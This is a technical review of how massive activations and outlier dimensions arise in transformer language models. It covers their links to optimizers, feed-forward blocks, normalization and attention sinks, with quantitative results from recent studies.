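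Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon, so changing only the optimizer helped very little at this scale. The team also tried two other changes, a normalization with a single scale and a learned matrix that mixes the dimensions right after the embedding table and again before the unembedding. Excess kurtosis in Muon models was still 67 with one change and 703 with the other, but fell to 0.04 with both. A longer run on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

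The poor result for Muon alone is limited evidence against Adam's role, because developers usually apply Muon only to the weight matrices inside the blocks and leave other parameters to Adam. Park and colleagues left the embedding layers to Adam, which is why they added the mixing matrix. When they trained the embeddings with Muon too, excess kurtosis was 361, so some of the remaining concentration probably came from Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the fair point that the optimizer's contribution to the final result still has to be separated from the architecture's.

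In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest to the median entry. Muon had the lowest ratio. Shampoo had the highest, although it is non-diagonal and a close relative reduced outliers in experiments by He and colleagues. Higher learning rates raised the ratio with every optimizer.

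The two teams may disagree about Shampoo because they measured at different places in the model. Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio just before the unembedding, and outliers at the end of a model seem to have partly different causes from those elsewhere. Indeed, He and colleagues found that their Outlier Protected block made little difference to kurtosis there. Even so, the claim that non-diagonal optimizers remove outliers is too broad.

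Changing the optimizer after pretraining seems to have little effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon and found nearly identical weight distributions and only small differences in activation kurtosis. This is expected, because an optimizer that doesn't favor particular axes wouldn't specifically undo an existing alignment with them.

### Alignment and size

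Fully explaining the alignment with single coordinates still wouldn't explain why a model's vector at the first token is thousands of units long. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it can reduce the largest entry by a factor of at most √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Only some of the results above look like pure rotations by this standard.

In the optimizer comparison by Kaul and colleagues, OrthoAdam lowered the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. A model of that kind has 768 dimensions, and a vector of length 432 pointing in a random direction would have a largest entry of about 53. OrthoAdam may therefore have spread the vectors across more coordinates while leaving their length roughly unchanged. In their 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered the largest value at the first token from 56,798 to 182. Spreading alone could do that only in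 a space of nearly 100,000 dimensions, and the model has at most a few thousand, so the vector itself must have become far shorter.

Models trained with Adam can also have much smaller activations. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, using softmax-1 with Adam cut the largest first-token value from 7,018 to 1,134. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that most methods for preventing massive activations during training change the attention mechanism or the normalization, not the optimizer.

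McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, kept the architecture and AdamW fixed and varied the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. With no decay, the activation didn't peak within the period they observed.

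Their measurements also suggest how Adam keeps large dimensions large. They compared growth from the gradient with shrinkage from weight decay for the weights that write to each dimension. In the Pythia models, a suite with public checkpoints from throughout training, the decay strength is 0.01, while the raw gradient supplies growth of only about 0.0001. But Adam divides the gradient by the square root of v, which is small for weights with small, steady gradients. After this rescaling, the growth exceeded 0.01 for the large dimensions and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. The measure doesn't predict which large dimensions stay large until the end of training, since some that later collapsed scored as high as those that didn't.

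Models may form large vectors because normalization shrinks the gradient at a token in proportion to 1/‖h‖. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a 51-million-parameter model by removing the large dimensions one at a time. The product of gradient and vector size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 throughout, and removing the largest dimension had no special effect. The gradient depends on the length of the whole vector, which a rotation doesn't change. The benefit of a long vector therefore doesn't explain why the length is concentrated on one axis. Something else, such as the optimizer, must explain that.

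### What the number of a dimension means

McClendon and colleagues also repeated training runs with different random seeds. At the end of three Pythia-410m runs, the largest dimensions at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first; 110, 345 and 27 in the second; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no dimension appearing twice. In the default run, the final top three had settled as the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The team's own 51-million-parameter model had its largest value first in dimension 221, then in 308 and finally in 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. Its top three dimensions were the same for ten unrelated passages.

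These dimensions have different numbers in runs with different seeds, which shows that chance determines the number early in training. The seeds alone don't show that the dimensions lack meaning, because a dimension that encoded a real concept would also have a different number in each run. Swapping the numbers of two dimensions throughout a model changes nothing, even under Adam, because each weight keeps its own gradient statistics. Two separately trained models would match only by coincidence, so the match between Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B strengthens the case that Mixtral descends from Mistral.

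Alignment with an axis is not evidence for or against a dimension representing a concept. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are artefacts of the optimizer with no meaningful counterpart in the text, but they base this on the same dimensions being large for every input, not on alignment. Adam could pull a useful feature onto an axis just as it does a constant. Many last-layer outlier dimensions are aligned with an axis and also track how common the predicted token is.

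A model doesn't need its outliers to lie on axes, and engineers already make use of this. QuaRot, a quantization method that He and colleagues discuss, rotates a trained model to spread its large values over many dimensions, so that 4-bit numbers can represent them. Before any rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but its largest values are in different dimensions and are much smaller.

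## How does a massive activation arise, and why at the first token?

A massive activation usually begins in a feed-forward block near the start of the model. The block responds very strongly to one direction in its input, and the first token's vector reliably lines up with that direction because the first token can attend only to itself. The evidence is strongest for LLaMA2-7B. For other models, researchers disagree about which layer produces the activation and whether the trigger is a direction or a single dimension.

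### The life cycle of one value

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models by recording the residual stream and each block's output at every depth. They call a token with massive activations a *spike token*. In LLaMA2-7B, the activations of future spike tokens are ordinary in size until block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of layer 2. This block outputs extreme values in a few dimensions, and adding its output to the residual stream creates the massive activations.

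Over the next 57 blocks, these values hardly change, because each block typically adds only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same dimensions. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the dimensions back to the ordinary range.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
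| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Even-numbered blocks are feed-forward and odd-numbered blocks are attention. In these six models, only feed-forward blocks write the massive activation, but attention blocks help cancel it, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block cancels it alone.

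In experiments centred on Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, after the cancellation. They can't yet explain why.

### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU. For a normalized input x, the block computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. Each intermediate unit i therefore takes two weighted sums of the same input, gᵢ·x and uᵢ·x, applies SiLU to the first and multiplies the two together. W_down then writes the products to the residual dimensions.

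Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that, for spike tokens, SiLU hardly changes the vector of gate values in the blocks that write and cancel massive activations. With SiLU(z) ≈ z, dimension k of the output becomes

output_k ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀ S_k x

where S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives the strength of the response along it. For the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than all the others. If s is its eigenvector, with length one, then

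output_k ≈ λ (s·x)²

Setting aside learned scale factors, normalization gives x a length of √d, so s·x = √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. Hence

output_k ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the published derivation has λ√d · cos θ instead. This must be a slip, because the line before it contains the squared projection.

LLaMA2-7B has d = 4,096. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, an input with a cosine of 0.9 to s gives an output of about 1,659, while a cosine of 0.05 gives about 5. The first cosine is 18 times the second, but the output is 324 times as large. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/64, which gives an output of only 0.5. Without the square, even a cosine of 0.9 would give 29, far too little for a massive activation.

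### Few dimensions, rising together, in fixed ratios

Massive activations occur in few dimensions because few of the matrices S_k are large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the size of the underlying weight products for every output dimension in every feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B. The exceptionally large products were all in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations, and they belonged to the dimensions where those activations occur.

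The affected dimensions rise together because their matrices have almost the same main eigenvector, so an input aligned with it activates all of them. The ratios between their activations stay nearly fixed because the factor d · cos²θ is the same for each dimension and cancels, leaving the ratio of the eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue produces a negative activation, such as the −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B.

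Measurements that Sun, Chen and colleagues published two years earlier fit this explanation well. Across 100 sequences, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B both have a standard deviation of 5.5 per cent of their mean, although one mean is 1.7 times the other. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations are 1.1 and 1.0 per cent of the mean. If both activations were multiplied by a shared factor that varies between sequences, their standard deviations would match in this way.

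The four unusually large magnitudes in their short-sentence example also fit, since the ratio of the larger two (2,622 and 1,547) is 1.69 and the ratio of the smaller two (802 and 477) is 1.68. If the smaller pair belongs to the full stop, the formula implies that the full stop's cosine to s is about 55 per cent of the first token's.

### A direction or a single dimension?

Mao and colleagues dispute the step that replaces SiLU(z) with z. They compared the first token's gate values before and after SiLU in six models. In LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changed them fairly little, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81. The figures were 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B, and 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues limited their detailed derivation to LLaMA2-7B and acknowledged that the details differ in other models.

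The alternative explanation by Mao and colleagues starts from one entry of the normalized input, which is dimension 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. For one random sequence, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four tokens. Every other entry at the first token was below 2 in magnitude.

As this entry's value v grows, SiLU either passes a unit's gate value through almost unchanged or sets it close to zero, depending on the sign of the unit's weight for that dimension. The block's output then approaches v² times a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of that vector comes from one of the 8,192 intermediate units, number 1417, which writes mainly to the dimensions with massive activations.

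The two derivations are more alike than the dispute suggests. In both, the output grows with the square of the input's component along some trigger direction, and the affected dimensions depend on a few intermediate units. SiLU could leave those few units nearly unchanged while setting thousands of others close to zero. The low similarity scores in the Qwen models don't rule this out, because they are computed over all units at once.

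Mao and colleagues also tested their claim by intervention. They gave the feed-forward block random input vectors and moved each vector's largest entry to a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared in the output when that dimension was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. When they set dimension 894 to −25 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences, the massive activations disappeared.

However, this last experiment also counts against a single-dimension trigger. The first token normally receives 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer. This share stayed about the same when dimension 894 was set to zero or to any other replacement value down to −2.5, and dropped only at more negative values. If dimension 894 alone controlled the effect, an ordinary value should have stopped it. Other dimensions probably contribute to the trigger, which is easier to explain if the trigger is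 a direction.

### Where super weights come in

The sum over units in the formula for output_k shows how a single weight can matter so much. Suppose unit i has an exceptionally large weight to dimension k, and its incoming weight vectors gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction. That unit then dominates S_k, with

λ ≈ W_down[k,i] · ‖gᵢ‖ · ‖uᵢ‖

and s lies along gᵢ. If the same unit also has large weights to other dimensions, those dimensions share its trigger.

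Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this arrangement in LLaMA2-7B and note that it agrees with earlier work on super weights. Mao and colleagues used a different method. They identified input dimension 310 as this model's trigger and looked for the units that respond to it most strongly. They found units 7890, which has the model's super weight, and 10411.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) attributes massive activations to large feed-forward weights, which it calls "massive weights". According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, its main result is that performance collapses when these weights are perturbed.

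Super weights may also have a role in the cancellation. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that the most extreme activations inside the feed-forward blocks occur at layers 2, 3 and 21 of 24. One would expect this model to write massive activations and cancel them at roughly those depths, although the paper doesn't make this connection.

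### Why the first token lines up

A token with the right vector could trigger the amplifier at any position. The first token differs from the others because of what attention does to it. Each head's weighted average contains only one vector there, with a weight of 1, so the block's output is

attention(x₁) = (Σ W_O W_V) x₁

where the sum runs over the heads and W_V and W_O are each head's value and output matrices. The matrix in brackets is the same for every prompt. At later tokens, the output is a mixture that depends on the preceding text.

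Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of tokens became spike tokens in first position. The embeddings of the few exceptions are still close to their values from before training.

A fixed linear map alone doesn't explain this result, because it generally gives different outputs for different inputs. The embeddings of nearly all tokens must also have something in common that the map can turn towards s. The exceptions support this, because they are tokens whose embeddings training has barely changed. The vectors don't have to be similar in other respects. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens point in quite different directions just before block 4 and become almost identical only after it.

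*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test from *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into an attention sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but scaling up its whole vector did not. These experiments measured attention, not massive activations, but they suggest that the first position is special because the token there can attend only to itself.

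Peng and colleagues propose that feed-forward blocks detect the first token partly by the length of its attention output. They model the vectors that attention averages as vectors of length one that all have the same cosine α to a common axis. For attention weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of the average is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ²

At the first token, Σ pᵢ² and the length are both 1. With α = 0.5 and equal attention to 16 tokens, the length falls to about 0.54 because the parts of the vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

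Measured lengths in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B decrease from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. But the drop from the first token to the second is small, and in Llama 3.2 1B it is only from 1.04 to 1.03. Such small gaps can hardly explain why massive activations appear at the first token and rarely at the second. In the model, the average also has the same component along the common axis at every position, so it doesn't explain why the first token's vector ends up in a consistent direction.

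Some models may not detect the first position. Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence token and counted the attention heads that give the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such heads fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, with nearly all of the loss in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 87 to 2 per cent. They suspect that training with sliding-window attention, which hides distant tokens, kept Mistral from learning to use the position, but they did not investigate this in detail. The vocabulary test didn't include a Mistral model.

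None of this explains why training would produce such a mechanism at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first token is a convenient place to store a constant because it is the only token available for every prediction in a text. They didn't test this idea.

### Full stops and other delimiters

A full stop can attend to everything before it, but in the early layers of LLaMA2-7B it attends mostly to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to the learned scale factors of normalization. Scaling makes a vector longer when its large entries coincide with large factors, as they do in the embeddings of delimiters such as the full stop. The scaled vectors are unusually long, so many heads attend mostly to the delimiter itself. Its attention output is then close to what it would be if the delimiter came first, and the feed-forward block amplifies it in the same way.

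This explanation is incomplete. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break in a text has massive activations, although later ones start from the same embedding. In LLaMA2-13B, delimiters don't have them. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that delimiters are suitable places for massive activations because they carry little meaning that a large constant could overwrite, but that would apply equally to later full stops.

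### The Massive Emergence Layer

Shi and colleagues attribute more of the process to normalization. They call the layer where massive activations first appear the *Massive Emergence Layer*, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In earlier layers, the normalization before the feed-forward block gives the first token's vector about the same length as the others. At layer 7, this normalization produces a much longer vector for the first token, with more of its squared length in the dimensions that have the largest scale factors. The feed-forward block then amplifies the vector further.

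Much of the difference from the amplifier account is only in how the scale factors are counted. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat them as part of the weight matrices that follow, so those matrices' eigenvalues already include any effect of the scale factors.

To separate the two contributions, Shi and colleagues removed each component of the emergence layer in turn. Without the normalization, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. This would be expected even if the scale factors had no special role, because removing the normalization also removes the rescaling to length √d. If the raw vector is shorter than √d, a quadratic amplifier produces a much smaller output.

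Without the feed-forward block, Qwen3-4B still produced a massive activation in the middle layers, which then faded. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains massive activations. But the activation that appeared without this block must have come from other parts of the model, so a single layer is probably not the only source.

Studies mostly agree on the layer where massive activations emerge. For Qwen3-8B, both Shi and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues find layer 7, whose feed-forward block is block 14. The findings differ for Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues place its emergence layer at 6, and at 7 for the instruction-tuned version, while Peng and colleagues find that the first token already has a long vector in a fixed direction after two layers. Mao and colleagues also find the responsible block in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B,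 a fine-tuned version of that model. Different criteria for the start of a massive activation might explain the gap.

### Other feed-forward designs and weight decay

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether massive activations depend on SwiGLU by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each come to only 10 billion.

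| Feed-forward design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| None (attention blocks instead) | 637 | 10.8 |

All four models developed massive activations, so SwiGLU isn't necessary for them. Squaring isn't necessary either. A GELU block applies a function similar to SiLU to one weighted sum and doesn't multiply two sums together, so for large inputs its output grows only in proportion to the input. Yet the GELU model's largest activation was nearly as large as the SwiGLU model's.

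Both designs use a non-linear function, which can keep a block's response small for most inputs and let it rise steeply for a few. This may be why both produce massive activations in a single step. In the linear and attention-only models, the values build up over many layers and reach less than a fifth of that size.

Training settings affect the size of massive activations as much as the design of the block does. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the SwiGLU model rose to 12,275, more than three times the baseline, while perplexity worsened slightly to 10.4. McClendon and colleagues also found that weaker decay allows larger peaks. Doubling the training data lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor guide to how well a model has learned, and differences in raw values between models can reflect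 their training settings.

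## Do recurring dimensions reflect attention sinks?

Some recurring dimensions reflect attention sinks. In a standard transformer, a dimension with massive activations usually accompanies an attention sink at the same token, because normalization turns the large values into a fixed signal that attention heads can pick out. But researchers have trained models with many sinks and no very large activations, and models with enormous activations and few sinks, so finding one doesn't prove the other is present. Dimensions that are large on most tokens are a separate case, and they remain in released models that have lost their massive activations.

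### From a large value to a fixed key

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all from the token's normalized vector. For a query q and the key k of an earlier token, it then computes the logit

q · k / √d_head

where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors (128 in LLaMA2-7B). Softmax turns these logits into the weights for the head's sum of value vectors. A token becomes a sink in this head if its key gives a higher logit than the other keys for nearly every query.

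Most current language models normalize only the copy of the vector that a block reads, a design called *pre-norm*. Suppose a spike token has the values 2,557 and −1,507 in two of its 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA2-7B, and 0.5 in all the others. Its length is

√(2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.5²) ≈ 2,968

and RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/2,968, or about 0.0216. The result is about 55 and −32 in the two large dimensions and 0.01 everywhere else. For a token with 0.5 in every dimension, the same operation would turn each 0.5 into 1. The two large values thus shrink the rest of the vector to about a hundredth of its usual size. Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted this step in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, where the normalized vectors of both spike tokens had two clearly non-zero entries.

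Normalization also gives almost the same result every time. The two values rise and fall together, so if both are 5.5 per cent lower in another prompt, the result is still 55 and −32. Even the smaller pair in the short-sentence example, with magnitudes of 802 and 477, comes out at about 55 and 33. The differences between spike tokens were in their small entries, which contribute little after normalization.

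The head's key matrix has one row of weights for each residual dimension. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows for the two large dimensions, the spike token's key is approximately

k ≈ 55 w₁ − 32 w₂

which contains nothing that depends on the prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two of the directions available to a head. Their derivation leaves out the rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys in Llama models according to position.

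A spike token can attract attention because its key is always in the same place, so training can move a head's queries towards it. In sink heads, ordinary queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while in other heads they don't, and attention depends on the text. The spike token's large magnitude doesn't itself attract attention, because normalization gives every vector a length of 64, apart from the learned scale factors.

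The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate it with one head of each kind, using t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) give some independent support in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, where they find that the angles between the first token's key and other tokens' queries are typically small.

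Softmax then exaggerates the difference. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first token's logit exceeds each of the others by the same amount. A lead of 5 gives the first token 13 per cent of the attention, a lead of 7 gives it 52 per cent, and a lead of 10 gives it 96 per cent.

### What a sink may be for

Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head cannot ignore every token when none is relevant. Su and colleagues call the most common explanation the "no-op" theory: the head sends its surplus attention to a token that contributes very little. If a sink takes 95 per cent of the attention and its value vector is close to zero, the head outputs only a twentieth of what the other tokens would contribute without the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's value vectors are unusually short.

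Removing the sink can make a model's predictions much worse, even though the sink token carries little meaning. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the researchers who named the phenomenon were trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were dropped, and keeping four of them brought it back down. The no-op theory explains this well, because without a sink the surplus attention has to go to tokens with ordinary value vectors.

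In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention block blends information from different tokens, so many blocks in a row could make the tokens' vectors too similar. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026) extend this idea across layers, proposing that models mix tokens broadly in early layers, mix little in the middle layers and refine selected information in late layers. They also propose that massive activations control both the attention pattern and how compressed the representations are.

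Sun, Canziani and colleagues favor a third view, that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby context. They observe that, apart from the sink itself, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the query. Suppose such a head can attend to 4,000 distant tokens, each with a logit of 0, a sink with a logit of 10, and one nearby token. If the nearby token is relevant and has a logit of 12, it gets 86 per cent of the attention despite the sink. If it is irrelevant and also has a logit of 0, the distant tokens together get 15 per cent. Without the sink, they would get nearly all the attention, and the head would output an average of unrelated text.

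These three views overlap considerably. A head that does almost nothing also mixes very little information between tokens, and both effects could be useful mainly when the nearby text contains nothing relevant. An experiment that removes sinks by giving heads another way to switch off therefore can't distinguish between the first two views.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes a different reading, in which the model uses the sink to store information and retrieve it later. This is hard to apply to the first token, which receives nothing from the rest of the prompt and so could only store information about itself. A full stop later in the text could in principle hold a summary of what came before it, but if it had massive activations, its normalized vector would have little room for one.

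In another proposal, the attention sink comes first and causes the massive activation during training. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that attention sinks can concentrate gradients at the sink token, since all later tokens attend to it, and they treat massive activations as a response to this. McClendon and colleagues found that normalization shrinks a token's gradient in proportion to 1/‖h‖, so a longer vector would receive a smaller gradient. This suggests how such a response could work.

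### The 2024 claim and its evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite causal direction, that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on their tokens. They argued that attention shifts just after the activations appear. In LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the tokens with massive activations, which emerge immediately before. They also argued that sinks and massive activations occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations and only that token is a sink, while in LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2 the delimiters with massive activations are sinks as well.

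They also separated what the sink tokens add to an attention block's output from what all other tokens add. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the contribution from the sink tokens, "Summer" and the first full stop, was nearly identical at every token, and it was similar for other prompts. They concluded that models use massive activations to give attention a constant bias term, like the b in y = Wx + b.

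If that is their purpose, a model with such a bias built in shouldn't need them. The team tested this by giving each head an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, which are trained weights and don't depend on the input:

output = softmax(q · [K, k′] / √d) · [V, v′]

They trained three models: a standard GPT-2, one with a sink token added before every text, and one with these explicit attention biases. All three performed equally well. Only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations, and its largest values rose gradually with depth.

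The second model's extra token still has to get its key from the residual stream, so its vector needs some way to produce a fixed key, whereas the third model's extra key bypasses the stream. The same team saw something similar in DINOv2-reg, an image model with additional learned "register" tokens. Its massive activations moved from image patches to one of the registers, which then received most of the attention the team examined.

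Gu and colleagues tested which part of the bias matters. Adding only a learned key, with its value fixed at zero, drew the sink away from the first token, whereas adding only a learned value had no effect on the sink. Model performance was comparable. This fits the no-op theory better than the idea that heads need to add a particular constant. But their models were small, like the GPT-2 model in the 2024 experiment.

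These experiments show that attention heads don't need massive activations when they have a fixed key that doesn't come from a real token. Because that key replaced the real token as the sink, the experiments don't establish that a real token needs massive activations to become one. Testing that requires suppressing massive activations some other way, in models without extra keys.

### Sinks without massive activations

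Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained such models with 7 billion parameters in 2026. They measured sinks with a metric from Gu and colleagues, in which a head counts as a sink head if the attention it gives the first token, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. The *sink ratio* is the share of heads that meet this threshold. It tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need texts of equal length.

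| Training variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich variant, normalizing queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Conditional gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

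Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can write to the residual stream. With it, the largest activation fell by 86 per cent, but the sink ratio hardly changed. In the variant that normalizes only queries and keys on the input side, the largest activation was 92, too small to count as massive under the 2024 definition, but 42 per cent of heads still had a sink.

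From this variant, Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that the outliers serve mainly to influence queries and keys. The drop may have another cause. If the values no longer pass through normalization, a massive activation would go straight into the sink token's value vector and from there into the output of every head that attends to that token. Training could then discourage such activations, regardless of their effect on the keys.

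DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a huge entry is no more useful than a moderately large one. A huge entry also can't shrink the others, so a large value can no longer produce a sparse, constant vector. Yet the sink ratio rose to 61 per cent. The first token was still the sink, and the study doesn't identify how the model made it one.

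Work on older architectures suggests that transformers can form attention sinks in several ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned constant added to the queries, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. The position encoding gives the first token a constant component from the start. But models that lack any one of these components also develop sinks, so transformers probably don't all use the same circuit.

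Qiu and colleagues had much less success with DynamicTanh. In their 2-billion-parameter models, training diverged unless they lowered the learning rate to 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's. The final loss was then 0.259 higher than the baseline's, which corresponds to a perplexity about 30 per cent higher. The learning rate may account for much of the disagreement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0003, already below the rate Qiu and colleagues needed to make DynamicTanh stable. At such a rate, DynamicTanh might work well, while a standard model couldn't benefit from a higher learning rate. The sandwich variants also show sinks without massive activations, so that finding doesn't depend on this dispute.

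### Massive activations with few sinks

The last row of the table shows the reverse case. The model was trained on whole texts, but the loss excluded its predictions at the first 1,023 positions. Its sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 13.0 per cent, while its largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470. Perplexity was the same as the baseline's. When the loss covered positions 2,048 to 6,144, the sink ratio was 5.8 per cent and the largest activation was 30,634. When it covered positions 2,048 to 4,096, only 1.2 per cent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 7,193, but perplexity rose to 10.6.

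Changing the maximum length had no such effect. Models trained on all positions up to 256, 1,024 or 4,096 had sink ratios between 42 and 46 per cent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks develop mainly to support predictions from short contexts. This supports their view that sinks favor nearby text, though the low ratios may partly depend on where in a text they are measured. The models with low ratios were never trained to make predictions at early positions, so attention there may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the purpose of sinks.

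It also isn't clear why massive activations would be largest in models with so few attention sinks if they exist to create sinks. The activations might still support a few remaining sink heads, or they might have another use.

A second team, Kaul and colleagues, also removed the attention sink without removing the massive activations, as Vemula (2026) points out in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. They studied softmax-1, a softmax variant that lets a head do almost nothing without a sink, and the largest first-token value in the small GPT-2-style model stayed above 1,000.

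Together, the two kinds of result form a double dissociation, in which attention sinks and massive activations can each occur largely without the other. This is stronger evidence than either result alone, because if the results had only shown sinks without massive activations, massive activations might still have been sufficient to cause sinks.

Less extreme changes to training also move the sink ratio and the size of massive activations in opposite directions. Gu and colleagues found that raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio from 15 to 41 per cent, although much stronger decay eliminated sinks and ruined the model. McClendon and colleagues found that stronger decay makes massive activations smaller. In the 7-billion-parameter models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, removing weight decay raised the largest activation but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 per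 cent, while doubling the training data lowered the largest activation but raised the sink ratio to 63.3 per cent.

Normalization partly explains this. If the values 2,557 and −1,507 doubled, they would still normalize to 55 and −32, and the remaining entries would only fall from 0.01 to 0.005. Once an activation dominates its token's vector, making it larger barely changes the input to the attention heads.

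### Gates and the size of heads

Gating tests the purpose of sinks more directly. A conditional gate multiplies attention's output by factors that the model computes from the token's current vector, so the model can turn off a head's output when it isn't useful. With a separate gate for each output channel, the sink ratio fell to 4.5 per cent and the largest activation to 202. One gate per head gave almost the same result (6.4 per cent and 186).

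The gate's ability to respond to context matters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tried gates that could not do so. The sink ratio was 41 to 44 per cent with fixed learned values, 41.1 per cent when the gate depended only on a token's position, and 31.1 per cent when it depended only on the token's original embedding. The largest activation stayed above 1,700 in all of these models. A single context-dependent gate shared by all heads reduced it to 316 but left a sink ratio of 31.2 per cent, presumably because heads need to switch off at different times.

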